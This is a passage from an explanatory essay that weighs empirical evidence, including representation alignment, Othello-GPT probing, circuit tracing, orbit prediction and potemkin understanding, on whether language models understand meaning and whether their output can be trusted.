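In the photograph example, a model has English text and a large pile of pictures but nothing that connects them. There is a reason to think it could connect them anyway. Dogs and leads turn up together in photographs because they go together in the world, and they turn up together in sentences for the same reason. Pointwise mutual information measures how strongly two things go together:

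PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Suppose dogs appear in 10% of scenes, leads in 5%, and both in 4%. If they were unrelated, both would appear in 0.5%. They appear together 8 times as often as that, so their PMI, the natural log of 8, is about 2.1. A learner that saw only photographs and one that saw only text might both pick up on that association. With enough such associations, the two could end up representing the world in much the same way.

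Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that vision models and language models are coming to represent things in similar ways. They took about 1,000 captioned images from Wikipedia and gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models. A model represents each item as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in space. For each item, the researchers found the ten nearest pictures in the vision model's space and the ten nearest captions in the language model's space, then counted the items on both lists. They used the pairing of pictures with captions only to score the result.

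Larger and better language models agreed more with the vision models, even though they had learned only from text. But the highest score was only about 0.16, meaning fewer than two neighbours in ten were the same. Random lists would score about 0.01, so the agreement is small but well above chance. Huh and colleagues said they didn't know whether to regard 0.16 as strong agreement with a lot of noise or as weak agreement.

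Some of the apparent convergence disappeared in later checks. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that bigger networks can get higher similarity scores by chance. They shuffled the items to measure the scores that chance alone would produce, and corrected for them. After this correction, measures that compare the overall arrangement of items showed little convergence, but the agreement about near neighbours remained. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise reports that the link between a model's ability and its similarity to other models appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure.

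However, Bender and Koller asked for more than similarity; they wanted the model to match each word with its picture. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried to do this using only the distances between pictures and the distances between words.

Suppose a language model puts "dog" and "wolf" 2 units apart, "dog" and "cat" 5 apart, and "wolf" and "cat" 6 apart. (The numbers are invented.) A vision model has three unnamed groups of photographs, with groups 1 and 3 at a distance of 2, groups 1 and 2 at 5, and groups 2 and 3 at 6. Only one of the six possible ways to name the groups fits. Group 1 must be the dogs, group 2 the cats and group 3 the wolves. In general, the software looks for the pairing π that minimises

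Σ (Xᵢⱼ − Y₍π(i), π(j)₎)²,

where X holds the distances between groups of pictures and Y the distances between words. This is called a quadratic assignment problem, and it quickly becomes hard. Ten categories already allow 3,628,800 pairings, and real distances never match exactly.

Schnaus and colleagues tested many vision and language models on four collections of pictures. They found that in many cases the software could match the categories without any labelled examples. They also built a classifier that named pictures with what they call "non-trivial" accuracy, without anyone linking images to text.

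This contradicts at least part of the prediction, because the pattern of distances sometimes connects the pictures with the words, and Bender and Koller thought that nothing in the data could. But the results have considerable limits. Schnaus and colleagues developed a method for picking sets of categories that were likely to match well, so their successes don't represent the average set. They also supplied the category names and built in the assumption that distances between pictures should correspond to distances between words, which a learner left alone with the two piles might never think of. And some popular vision models were trained on captions, so the cleanest results come from models that weren't.

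Matching whole categories is also much easier than the tasks Bender and Koller described, which Schnaus and colleagues didn't test. To find what Kim called cute, a system has to pick out one region of one photograph, and to count the jumping dogs, it has to tell jumping from standing.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) applies findings of this kind to the octopus. It rejects the grander idea that models are converging on a "Platonic" representation of reality, partly because Huh and colleagues describe underlying events and their probabilities, which are not representations that models could converge on. The reply to Bender and Koller doesn't depend on that idea. If the relations among the octopus's words roughly match those among the islanders' coconuts, ropes and mangos, he could match many of the words to things on the day he reached the beach, perhaps without anybody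 pointing.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that no measure of correlation can establish what a representation is about, citing the "disjunction problem" from philosophy. If a creature's internal "dog" signal also goes off for wolves at dusk, it could mean "dog" and sometimes be wrong, or it could mean "dog or wolf at dusk" and always be right. Statistics about when the signal occurs fit both interpretations. This is a good objection to treating alignment as proof of meaning. It does less to defend the photograph prediction, which was about whether a system could give the right answer. It also applies to a model that learned from captioned photographs, and Bender and Koller thought such a model could learn meaning.

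People mention black sheep disproportionately often, which is a practical reason to doubt that text and pictures always match. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) compared the colours that people see in 521 common objects with the colours that language models associated with them. The models' answers were closer to the skewed pattern in text than to what people see, and models that had also learned from pictures did better. This is some of the best evidence for Bender and Koller, because it compares text-only models with others and identifies what the text lacks.

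In 2020, according to Branwen, Harley Turan found that GPT-3 could give plausible hex codes for emoji. A hex code is six characters that specify a screen colour, such as FFD700 for gold. Web pages are full of these codes, so a model can learn a lot about colours from text alone.

### Translation without a dictionary

Engineers usually train translation software on pairs of sentences with the same meaning. In unsupervised translation, the software gets text in each language but no pairs. Unsupervised translation would contradict Bender and Koller only if it worked as well as the usual method.

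BLEU, the standard score for machine translation, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human translation. The table gives scores for three kinds of system. Microsoft's MASS learned from separate collections of text. GPT-3 learned from mixed web text, and its input included some example translations.

| Direction | Best system trained on pairs | MASS (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) |
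|---|---|---|---|
| French to English | 35.0 | 34.9 | 39.2 |
| English to French | 45.6 | 37.5 | 32.6 |
| German to English | 40.2 | 35.2 | 40.6 |
| English to German | 41.2 | 28.3 | 29.7 |
| Romanian to English | 39.9 | 33.1 | 39.5 |
| English to Romanian | 38.5 | 35.2 | 21.0 |

GPT-3 roughly equalled or beat the systems trained on pairs when translating into English, though OpenAI suspected that the French and German scores in the first column were not the best available. It did much worse when translating out of English. About 93% of its training text was in English, so it had been trained to produce far more English than Romanian. If it had been unable to use the Romanian, it should have failed in both directions.

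The model didn't need the examples in its input either. Branwen cites a finding that a plain prompt, with "French:" before the sentence and "English:" after it, worked better than OpenAI's prompt with ten examples.

But GPT-3 didn't learn its languages separately. The web contains bilingual menus, subtitles, language lessons and pages that quote a foreign sentence and then explain it. Google researchers later counted more than 30 million translated pairs in the training text of PaLM, a language model from 2022, though nobody had deliberately included them. Removing such pairs made smaller models substantially worse at translation but had less effect on larger ones.

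MASS is the cleaner case, and it scored below the best system trained on pairs in every direction, though only by 0.1 from French to English. Systems like MASS also struggled with less similar languages, and one scored less than 1 in a 2019 test between English and Nepali. General-purpose chatbots have since overtaken specialised translation software on many language pairs, but they were trained on translations and people's ratings as well as plain text. So the condition Bender and Koller set has not clearly been met, although large text-only models came much closer than their argument would suggest.

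Bender and Koller offered a second interpretation in case a system did meet the translation challenge, which was that translation might not require understanding after all. Michael recalls a similar answer from a 2015 panel on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can identify what a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." When asked what it would mean if a statistical system passed, Leora Morgenstern, one of the people behind the challenge, replied, "then the WSC is not the test we thought it was."

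She turned out to be right. Systems later scored over 90% while still failing other tests of meaning, and researchers found accidental clues in the questions that made them easier than intended. So it can be reasonable to blame the test, provided that somebody then finds the fault in it. Bender and Koller's second interpretation doesn't require anyone to find a fault. If unsupervised translation fails, they can count that as support, and if it succeeds, they can say that translation didn't need understanding. Translation therefore can't test their claim unless they say what kind of success would show that the system had understood.

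Parts of the argument can still be tested, because the predictions about sums and photographs were definite enough that they could be proved wrong. *The Vector Grounding Problem* reads the octopus story in a way that would remove even those predictions. On this reading, the octopus's messages would have no meaning of their own even if they seemed sensible to people in every situation. That might be true, but no experiment on a model's answers could support or count against it.

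### How much do the extras matter?

The confound would be serious if training on ratings and pictures explained most of what chatbots can do. In 2023, OpenAI published GPT-4's results on a set of exams before and after training on human ratings. The average score on the multiple-choice questions was 73.7% before and 74.0% after, so the knowledge for those exams evidently came from the earlier stage of training. But OpenAI didn't publish full details of that stage, so outsiders can't be sure it used only text.

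*Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* (2024) describes H-Test, a set of tasks about how language looks and sounds. One task is to sort texts by whether they end with a punctuation mark. Language-only models did badly, and they did no better when given 50 examples instead of 4 or when they wrote out their reasoning. The study draws no conclusions about GPT-4's design because OpenAI had not described it thoroughly enough.

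It presents the failures as a result of learning language without senses. But a full stop at the end of a line is part of form, as Bender and Koller use the term. A better explanation may be that the models didn't receive all of the form. They get tokens rather than letters, and a token can hide how a word is spelled, where a punctuation mark sits, or which digits make up a long number. The models did learn only from language, but the results don't show that form contains too little information about meaning.

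It is also unclear what counts as "only text". Bender and Koller treat labelled pairs of sentences and interpreted unit tests as more than form, and ordinary web pages contain plenty of material that serves the same purpose, such as exam questions with answers, programs with their output, and forum replies marked as having solved the problem. If all of that counts as grounding, GPT-3 wasn't a text-only model either, and its correct sums don't contradict Bender and Koller's claim. But then the claim no longer covers the models they were writing about, which had learned from the same kind of web pages.

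To separate the explanations properly, researchers would have to train two large models on the same text, give only one of them pictures and ratings, and ask both the same questions. The colour comparison did something like this on a small scale. Developers of the largest models have little commercial reason to repeat it, since the model without pictures and ratings would be a worse product.

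## Evidence from inside the models and from their odd failures

Bender and colleagues wrote that a language model's text isn't grounded in "any model of the world", and gave the training data as their reason. They didn't report looking inside a model to check. Researchers can do this, up to a point, by studying activations, the thousands of intermediate numbers a network computes to predict a token. They can record these numbers, compare them with facts about the world, and change them to see what happens to the output.

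### A board that was never in the data

Some of the clearest evidence comes from Othello, a two-player game on an eight-by-eight grid. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other. Players must place each new disc so that it traps at least one of the opponent's discs between two of their own, and the trapped discs then flip over. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of the discs on the board, which keep changing.

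Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network of the same type as GPT, which they called Othello-GPT, to predict moves in Othello. It learned from 20 million lists of random legal moves, with one token for each square a player could use. Nothing in the lists showed that the squares form a grid, that there are two colours, or that discs flip.

On new games, the trained network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy but left out every game beginning with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. That removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate rose only to 0.02%.

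They then used a probe, a second, much smaller program that learns to predict some fact from a network's activations. Here it predicted whether a given square was empty, black or white. They trained the probe on positions where they knew the answer and tested it on others. Their best probe got 1.7% of the squares wrong.

That number means little without a comparison, because a probe might compute the board itself from traces of the moves. So Li and colleagues ran the same kind of probe on an untrained network with random settings, and the probe's error rate was about 26%. Most of what the probe found in Othello-GPT must therefore have come from training.

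But even an accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues changed the activations in the middle of a prediction until the probe's output for one disc, say the one on E6, switched from white to black. They left the list of moves unchanged. If the network relied on its record of the board, it should now predict the moves that would be legal with a black disc on E6.

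It nearly always did. Across 1,000 such changes, the network's predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting legal moves it left out and illegal ones it included. If its predictions hadn't responded to the change, the average would have been 2.68. The method also worked on 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, so the network couldn't have memorised anything about them. This is much stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy, because altering a trace of the board that the network didn't use wouldn't have changed its predictions in the right way.

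### What a probe can miss

Li and colleagues also tried simpler linear probes, which only add up the activations with different weights. These got more than 20% of the squares wrong, which suggested that the network encoded the board in a complicated way. A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the encoding was simple. The network recorded whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white, which makes sense because the network predicts both players' moves. A probe can therefore fail because researchers trained it to find the wrong description of the board.

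A probe can also make a network look more sophisticated than it is. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe could find the board even in a single-layer version of Othello-GPT. One layer probably leaves little room to replay a game move by move, so finding the board with a probe doesn't show that the network simulates play.

Othello is also an unusually favourable case. A list of moves determines the board exactly, and every list in the training data was complete and correct. The robot programs that Jin and Rinard used had a similar advantage. English text about restaurants leaves out most of what happens in them, and some of it is fiction or lies.

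### From Dallas to Austin

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic looked for intermediate steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Anthropic had trained it on more than plain text, so researchers can't use it to test Bender and Koller's claim about models trained on text alone. But Bender also says that the Claude models manipulate only form.

A single neuron in such a network often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a substitute network that imitates the original, using 30 million components called features. Only a few features are active at once, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas. The researchers then traced which features strengthened or weakened which others as the network produced an answer.

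One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completed with "Austin". The model might have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The trace showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". It also showed a shortcut alongside these two steps.

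Because the substitute is only an imitation, Lindsey and colleagues tested the result on Haiku itself. Haiku named other state capitals when they suppressed the Dallas features, and completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital when they suppressed the features for saying a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin wouldn't explain.

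In another test, Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", ending the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Changing those features at the line break changed how the line ended, but the same change at other points had no effect. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words like this in about half the poems they examined.

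Piantadosi and Hill guessed in 2022 that large models do some implicit planning, and the couplet is good evidence that they were right. It is weaker evidence for their account of communicative intent, because planning to end a line with "rabbit" is different from wanting to tell somebody something.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Even for those, they say they captured only a small fraction of what happened inside the model. They describe the examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist, but do not claim to know how common those mechanisms are.

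### How much anyone can read

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) describes a small set of internal patterns that Claude models can report on and use in silent reasoning. Each pattern corresponds to a word the model is ready to produce, whether or not it produces it. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude can describe these patterns when asked what it is thinking about, and can change them on request. It is less able to report on the rest of its processing.

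The paper compares this arrangement to the difference between thoughts that people can put into words and the unconscious processing that keeps them upright. Bergmann notes in *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* (2026) that many readers took this as a claim that the models are conscious like people. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have any experience. Their claim is about what the patterns do, so it supports functional understanding but does not address understanding in Searle's sense.

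Nobody has a complete account of how such a model works. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, lead author of the Dallas study, announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was turning from seeking such an account to safety work that could produce results within about 18 months. One reason, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), is that developers already need such research to catch and explain unwanted behaviour. Another is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their output reveals less about how they reached an answer. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

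Some researchers are more hopeful. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output, and not only at what activates it. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. One neuron responds to two unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it promotes the name "John". Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further, saying that researchers can now understand most neurons even in very large models, though he presents this as a working hypothesis. Understanding most neurons would still not explain how they work together.

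These gaps matter more to those who argue that a network has no model of the world, because they would need to know nearly everything about the network to show that. By contrast, one successful experiment can show that a network contains a usable record of an Othello board or of which state Dallas is in.

### The word "not"

Bender and colleagues cited experiments showing that models exploited accidental clues in test questions. The best-known is a 2019 study of BERT by Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao.

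In the test they examined, a system is given a reason and a conclusion and must choose which of two statements connects them. In an invented example, the reason is "It is raining", the conclusion is "You should take an umbrella", and the choices are "Umbrellas keep people dry" and "Umbrellas don't keep people dry". BERT had done almost as well as untrained people on this test. But Niven and Kao noticed that words such as "not" gave away some of the answers, so a system could beat chance without considering the reason or the conclusion.

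They added a second version of each question with the conclusion reversed. If the conclusion is "You should not take an umbrella", the right choice becomes "Umbrellas don't keep people dry". Each statement is now right in one version and wrong in the other, so its wording alone no longer helps to identify the right answer. BERT scored no better than chance on the altered test.

This shows convincingly that BERT's original score was not evidence of reasoning. It doesn't show that BERT contained no model of anything, since a system can use a shortcut and proper steps together, as Haiku did with Dallas. It is also weak evidence about later models, which are far larger and learned from much more text. The study's lasting lesson for test design is that a high score means little until someone has checked for easier ways to get it.

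### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network could predict something accurately without learning the law behind it. They took their example from astronomy. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, which also applies to problems that don't involve orbits.

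Vafa and colleagues trained a network of 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. In systems it had not seen before, its predictions of where the planets would go next explained more than 99.99% of the variation in their positions.

They then trained the network further on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system and had it predict the others. Somebody who knows Newton's law and learns a few of the forces on a planet can work out the rest, but the network's predictions were poor. They repeated the test with thousands of simulated systems and used software to search for the formula that best matched the network's answers.

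Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The software found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the software was used on a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law all five times.

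A light planet follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass, so its mass is hard to infer from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues therefore gave the network two of the true forces from every test orbit, which is enough to determine the effect of the masses. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the resulting formula was still wrong.

The experiment shows that near-perfect prediction doesn't guarantee a grasp of the underlying law. The network may still have a model of the solar system, since Kepler had one that didn't include Newton's forces. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can test only for a model that researchers specify in advance.

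Their results for Othello are also mixed. When they further trained a network that had learned from moves to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. They concluded that the network had recovered "enough of" the board to predict moves, but did not use the full board as its starting point for new tasks. Its training on moves did help with new questions about the board. A network with that training identified which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one without it.

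This is compatible with what Li and colleagues found. A network can rely on a record of the board to predict moves, the task it was trained on, and still use that record poorly for other tasks.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three general-purpose models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro). For each of five solar systems, they gave the models 450 positions of a planet around a sun, with the force at ten of them, and asked for the missing values. They didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the models had to work that out or find the pattern. The pattern is simple. Within one solar system the masses stay the same, so multiplying each number by the square of the planet's distance from the sun always gives the same result (about 0.0212 in the prompt they published). Most of the models' answers were poor, although Newton's law of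 gravitation appears in many texts of the kind they learned from.

### Defining a haiku and failing to write one

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines the gap between stating a rule and applying it. It begins with why exams work for people. A short exam can test only a few examples of a concept, but people tend to misunderstand concepts in a small number of regular ways. Somebody who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, when the middle line should have seven, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions are enough to reveal the mistake.

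If language models make different kinds of mistakes than people do, questions that test people's understanding may not reveal them. Mancoridis and colleagues say a model has "potemkin understanding" when it answers questions that would prove understanding in a person but still gets the concept wrong. The name comes from the fake villages of Russian legend. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, but then fills a gap in a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and correctly says that it doesn't.

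They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were right 94% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly:

| Task | Wrong answers overall | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether something is an example of the concept | About 27% | About 24% | 33% |
| Produce an example that meets certain conditions | 40% | 23% | 62% |
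| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 40% | 29% | 52% |

Mancoridis and colleagues report the first row as a failure rate of 0.55, because they double the error on yes-or-no questions so that guessing scores 1. The models therefore got just over a quarter of the questions wrong, not 55%.

The weakest part of the argument is the comparison with people. Mancoridis and colleagues say that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, and they give examples that support this, but they didn't measure how often people who can define a concept fail to apply it. Many economics students can recite the definition of Pareto optimality and still misidentify it in an exam. Some of the tasks also depend on rhymes or syllables, which are difficult for a model that receives tokens instead of letters and sounds, but that doesn't explain mistakes in game theory.

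The researchers accept that defining a concept correctly may not prove that even a person understands it. They therefore simulated a stricter initial test, in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly, and found only a modest improvement. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then got ten more questions right. That standard is severe, because a model that answered each question correctly 95% of the time would meet it only about 60% of the time.

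They also asked each model to judge its own examples. On a scale where 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means no better than guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.61. This inconsistency is harder to excuse than a wrong answer because it doesn't depend on anyone else's opinion of what counts as, say, a sunk cost fallacy. A person with a mistaken but stable idea of a haiku would still agree with their own examples.

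Two models trained to reason before answering did much better, with o3-mini scoring 0.03 and DeepSeek-R1 scoring 0.04. However, o3-mini's greater consistency didn't carry over to another test. When each model wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and then graded the answers, o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o.

Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the failure rates don't measure how often chatbots make such mistakes in late 2026. In mathematics, at least, the best systems can't be failing nearly so often. A long proof applies the same definitions many times, and one misapplied definition can ruin it, yet systems built on language models have now produced proofs of major results that pass a computer check. But those systems can make many attempts and discard the failures, which an ordinary user asking one question about game theory doesn't do. Their success in mathematics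 therefore doesn't show that models can now reliably apply the concepts they define in every subject.

### What each side can conclude

Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the reasoning behind the 2021 claim about models of the world. Its training data contained no boards, but it developed an internal record of the board and used it to predict moves. We therefore can't conclude that a network lacks something just because its training data leave it out. The Dallas experiment also showed that a commercial chatbot can use an intermediate fact about the world that appears in neither the question nor the answer.

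Bender and colleagues could reply that a record of a board isn't yet about a board. The researchers who trained the probe knew which squares were black and supplied the labels, much as a single thermometer reading labelled the two kinds of day in the ice cream diary. Nothing in Othello-GPT would enable it to recognise a wooden disc. This reply is fair, but anyone who makes it gives up the claim that the model has no structure matching the world and keeps only the claim that nothing connects the structure to the world. Research matching text-only models with vision models bears on that narrower claim, as does the philosophers' dispute over what makes an internal state a representation.

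People who think language models understand should be equally careful. Finding an internal record in one model doesn't show that any particular answer came from such a record rather than a shortcut. The orbit and potemkin studies show that a model can succeed at one task without being able to use the same concept in the next. Those failures count directly against the models' understanding in the functional sense, and they show that such understanding can be patchy, so a single test can't settle whether a model has it.

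Searle could accept all of these findings without changing his mind. Suppose he did Othello-GPT's arithmetic by hand, with 60 symbols that meant nothing to him as the inputs and outputs. His calculations would include the numbers that encode the board, but he wouldn't discover that he was playing a game. To him, the internal board would be more syntax, and only the people using the probe would be treating it as a board.

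The experiments do weaken his claim that there is no limit to the interpretations people could give the same symbols. Reading Othello-GPT's activations as an Othello board predicts what happens when a researcher changes the numbers for square E6, which reading them as stock-market prices would not. A different game with exactly the same structure would fit equally well, so the numbers don't determine a unique subject. But they rule out most of the alternatives, and this doesn't depend on anyone observing them.

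The odd failures give Searle no support either, since his verdict never depended on a machine's mistakes.

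## Does lack of understanding imply that output cannot be trusted?

People often conclude that a model's output shouldn't be believed because the model doesn't understand language. Bender and colleagues made a similar inference in passing in 2021, when they described people who ask a model for "dangerous knowledge", such as advice on avoiding tax. These people know the answer is "synthetic and therefore not credible", but treat it as a clue to what the training data contain and use it to improve their own searches. The word "therefore" implies that the answer isn't credible because of how it was produced. Bender and colleagues don't defend this inference, and their recommendations don't depend on it.

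Bender went further in a November 2024 lecture at Harvey Mudd College. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she said that when a language model's output is correct, it is "just by chance", and that people might as well ask a Magic 8 Ball. She added that letting the model retrieve relevant documents doesn't solve the problem, because the output is still papier-mâché even if it is made of good data.

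Bender's more recent advice is more careful. In a February 2026 lecture, she listed questions to ask about any AI system, including whether its input contains enough information to produce accurate output, where its training data came from, and how its developers validated it. None of her questions is about understanding. A pocket calculator does well on them, but a Magic 8 Ball fails because its only input, a shake, doesn't contain enough information to produce an accurate answer.

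### Experts, liars, calculators and Magic 8 Balls

Something can understand without being reliable, or be reliable without understanding:

| | Usually right | Often wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Understands | An honest expert | A liar |
| Doesn't understand | A pocket calculator | A Magic 8 Ball |

The liar understands the question and knows the answer, which makes the lie possible. The calculator understands nothing in Searle's sense, or in Bender and Koller's, because it doesn't recover its user's intent. If somebody means to type 21 × 3 but types 12 × 3, it shows 36. The Magic 8 Ball is a toy that displays a stock reply, such as "It is certain", when somebody shakes it.

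If a chatbot understands nothing, it belongs in the bottom row, but we still don't know which column. Bender put it with the Magic 8 Ball, but she would need evidence about its answers to justify that. The ball is equally likely to display "It is certain" whether somebody asks if Paris is in France or in Peru. A chatbot gives different answers to those two questions, and they are nearly always right, so its success isn't due to chance the way the ball's is.

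Bender may instead mean by "chance" that nothing in the way a chatbot produces its answers makes them likely to be true. Its correct answers would then be like those of a stopped clock, which shows the right time twice a day and gives anyone who looks at it then a true belief by luck. But a working clock doesn't understand time either, and its accuracy isn't luck, because its mechanism keeps the hands in step with the time. Whether a chatbot's correct answers are luck therefore depends on whether anything makes them likely to be true, and understanding is only one thing that could.

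Bender seems to accept this about some other machines. In the 2026 lecture she granted that models of how proteins fold, which are built on carefully constructed datasets, have proved useful to biologists. Such a model doesn't understand proteins in her sense or in Searle's, but biologists can rely on it to the extent that its predictions have matched real proteins.

### What each argument implies about mistakes

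Searle stipulated that nobody outside the room could tell its Chinese answers from a native speaker's, so his argument gives no reason to expect more mistakes from the room than from a native speaker. If he is right about the room, something could answer as well as a native speaker without understanding anything, which counts against distrusting output merely because the machine that produced it lacks understanding. The room is imaginary, so it shows only that this is possible. But Searle also said that his adding machine understood nothing, and people relied on such machines for their accounts for decades.

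Somebody who accepts Searle's argument has no reason to doubt what a chatbot outputs about train times, but does have good reason to disbelieve what it outputs about its own inner life. In Searle's 1990 version, the room's answer to a question about its favourite colour is that it likes blue. If nobody in the room has that preference, the answer is untrue, however natural it sounds. The same goes for a chatbot that produces "I know just how you feel".

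Bender and Koller predict mistakes only in certain cases. Their octopus manages small talk but fails when the islander, in a situation new to both of them, needs it to connect words with actual sticks and an actual bear. Someone who types a description of two pipes under the sink and asks a chatbot which one carries gas should worry about this kind of failure, since nobody has written about those pipes. The worry doesn't extend to a question like what the capital of Australia is, because people have written down the answer thousands of times. The argument also doesn't cover a chatbot that can accept a photograph of the pipes, since such a chatbot isn't a text-only model.

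The stochastic parrots paper gives a different reason for doubt, which is that nobody is accountable for the truth of the text. How much this matters depends on why people believe what others say.

### Testimony and instruments

In the 18th century David Hume held that we believe other people because we have found that their reports usually match the facts. Thomas Reid replied that people are naturally inclined to tell the truth and to believe one another, so a listener doesn't need a track record first. More recently Richard Moran has argued that telling somebody something is like giving a guarantee. The speaker takes responsibility for its truth, and a listener who believes the speaker accepts the guarantee.

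If nobody is accountable for a chatbot's text, Moran's reason for believing it no longer applies. Reid's probably doesn't either, because it depends on facts about human nature. But Hume's reason still applies. A student who finds that a chatbot's answers about French verbs keep matching the grammar book has some reason to expect the next one to match too.

Losing a reason to believe something doesn't give you a reason to think it false. A driver who finds an unsigned note that says "Bridge closed" can't hold anyone responsible for it, but would be foolish to conclude that the bridge is open. "Not credible" can mean either that there is no witness to believe or that the claim is probably wrong. Bender and colleagues give an argument only for the first. Even their imagined tax avoider treats the output as evidence of what the training data contain.

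People already rely on many things that can't vouch for anything. We trust a thermometer, for example, because somebody tested it against known temperatures, it hasn't changed since, and today's temperature is within the range it can measure.

Someone could try to rely on a chatbot as they would a thermometer, but a chatbot is harder to use this way. A thermometer's scale covers only the range in which its readings are accurate. A chatbot has no such markings, and its text looks much the same on subjects where it is nearly always right as on subjects where it is often wrong. Developers can also replace the model without changing the product's name, so last month's test may have been of a different model. People also tend to treat a chatbot's output as testimony because it comes in sentences.

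### How little fluency proves

An invented example shows why fluency is little help in judging whether an answer is right. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 800 are right. Of the right answers, 99% are fluent, but so are 97% of the wrong ones. Suppose also that 99% of the right answers pass some check, but only 2% of the wrong ones do.

| What the reader knows about an answer | Right answers like this | Wrong answers like this | Chance that the answer is right |
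|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| It is fluent | 792 | 194 | 80.3% |
| It passed the check | 792 | 4 | 99.5% |

The general rule, which is a form of Bayes' theorem, is

odds after = odds before × P(sign | right) / P(sign | wrong),

where the sign is whatever the reader has noticed. The odds start at 800 to 200, or 4 to 1. Fluency multiplies them by 99/97, which barely changes them. The check multiplies them by 99/2 and makes them 198 to 1.

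A reader can check a chatbot's output by, for example, running its code, multiplying two factors back together, or looking for a quotation in the book it supposedly comes from. These checks work the same way whether or not the chatbot understood the question.

Fluency is better evidence that an answer is right when the speaker is a person. People who don't know much about tax law tend to hesitate and misuse its terms. If 90% of people's right answers on the subject were fluent but only 30% of their wrong ones, hearing a fluent answer would triple the odds that it was right and raise the listener's confidence from 80% to about 92%. So although the habit of trusting fluent answers misleads people when they use chatbots, it works fairly well when they talk to each other.

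Bender is right to warn readers about fluency, but people often conclude too much from the warning. Someone who realises that a well-written paragraph is no evidence that its content is true should return to the 80% confidence they started with, not drop to zero. For real chatbots, the right starting figure depends on the task and has to be measured.

### A machine that doesn't care about the truth

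Critics have better arguments for distrusting a machine's output than simply inferring it from a lack of understanding. The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense. A bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is, whereas a liar has to pay attention to it in order to hide it. An example is a student who hasn't done the reading and just wants to sound knowledgeable. Such a student may get some things right by accident, and Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt's remark that bullshit "need not be false".

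Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to tell the truth, and if it has some, they reflect what its designers built it to do, which was to produce convincing text. They call this indifference "soft" bullshit. They are less certain that ChatGPT produces "hard" bullshit, which also involves an attempt to mislead people about the speaker's aims.

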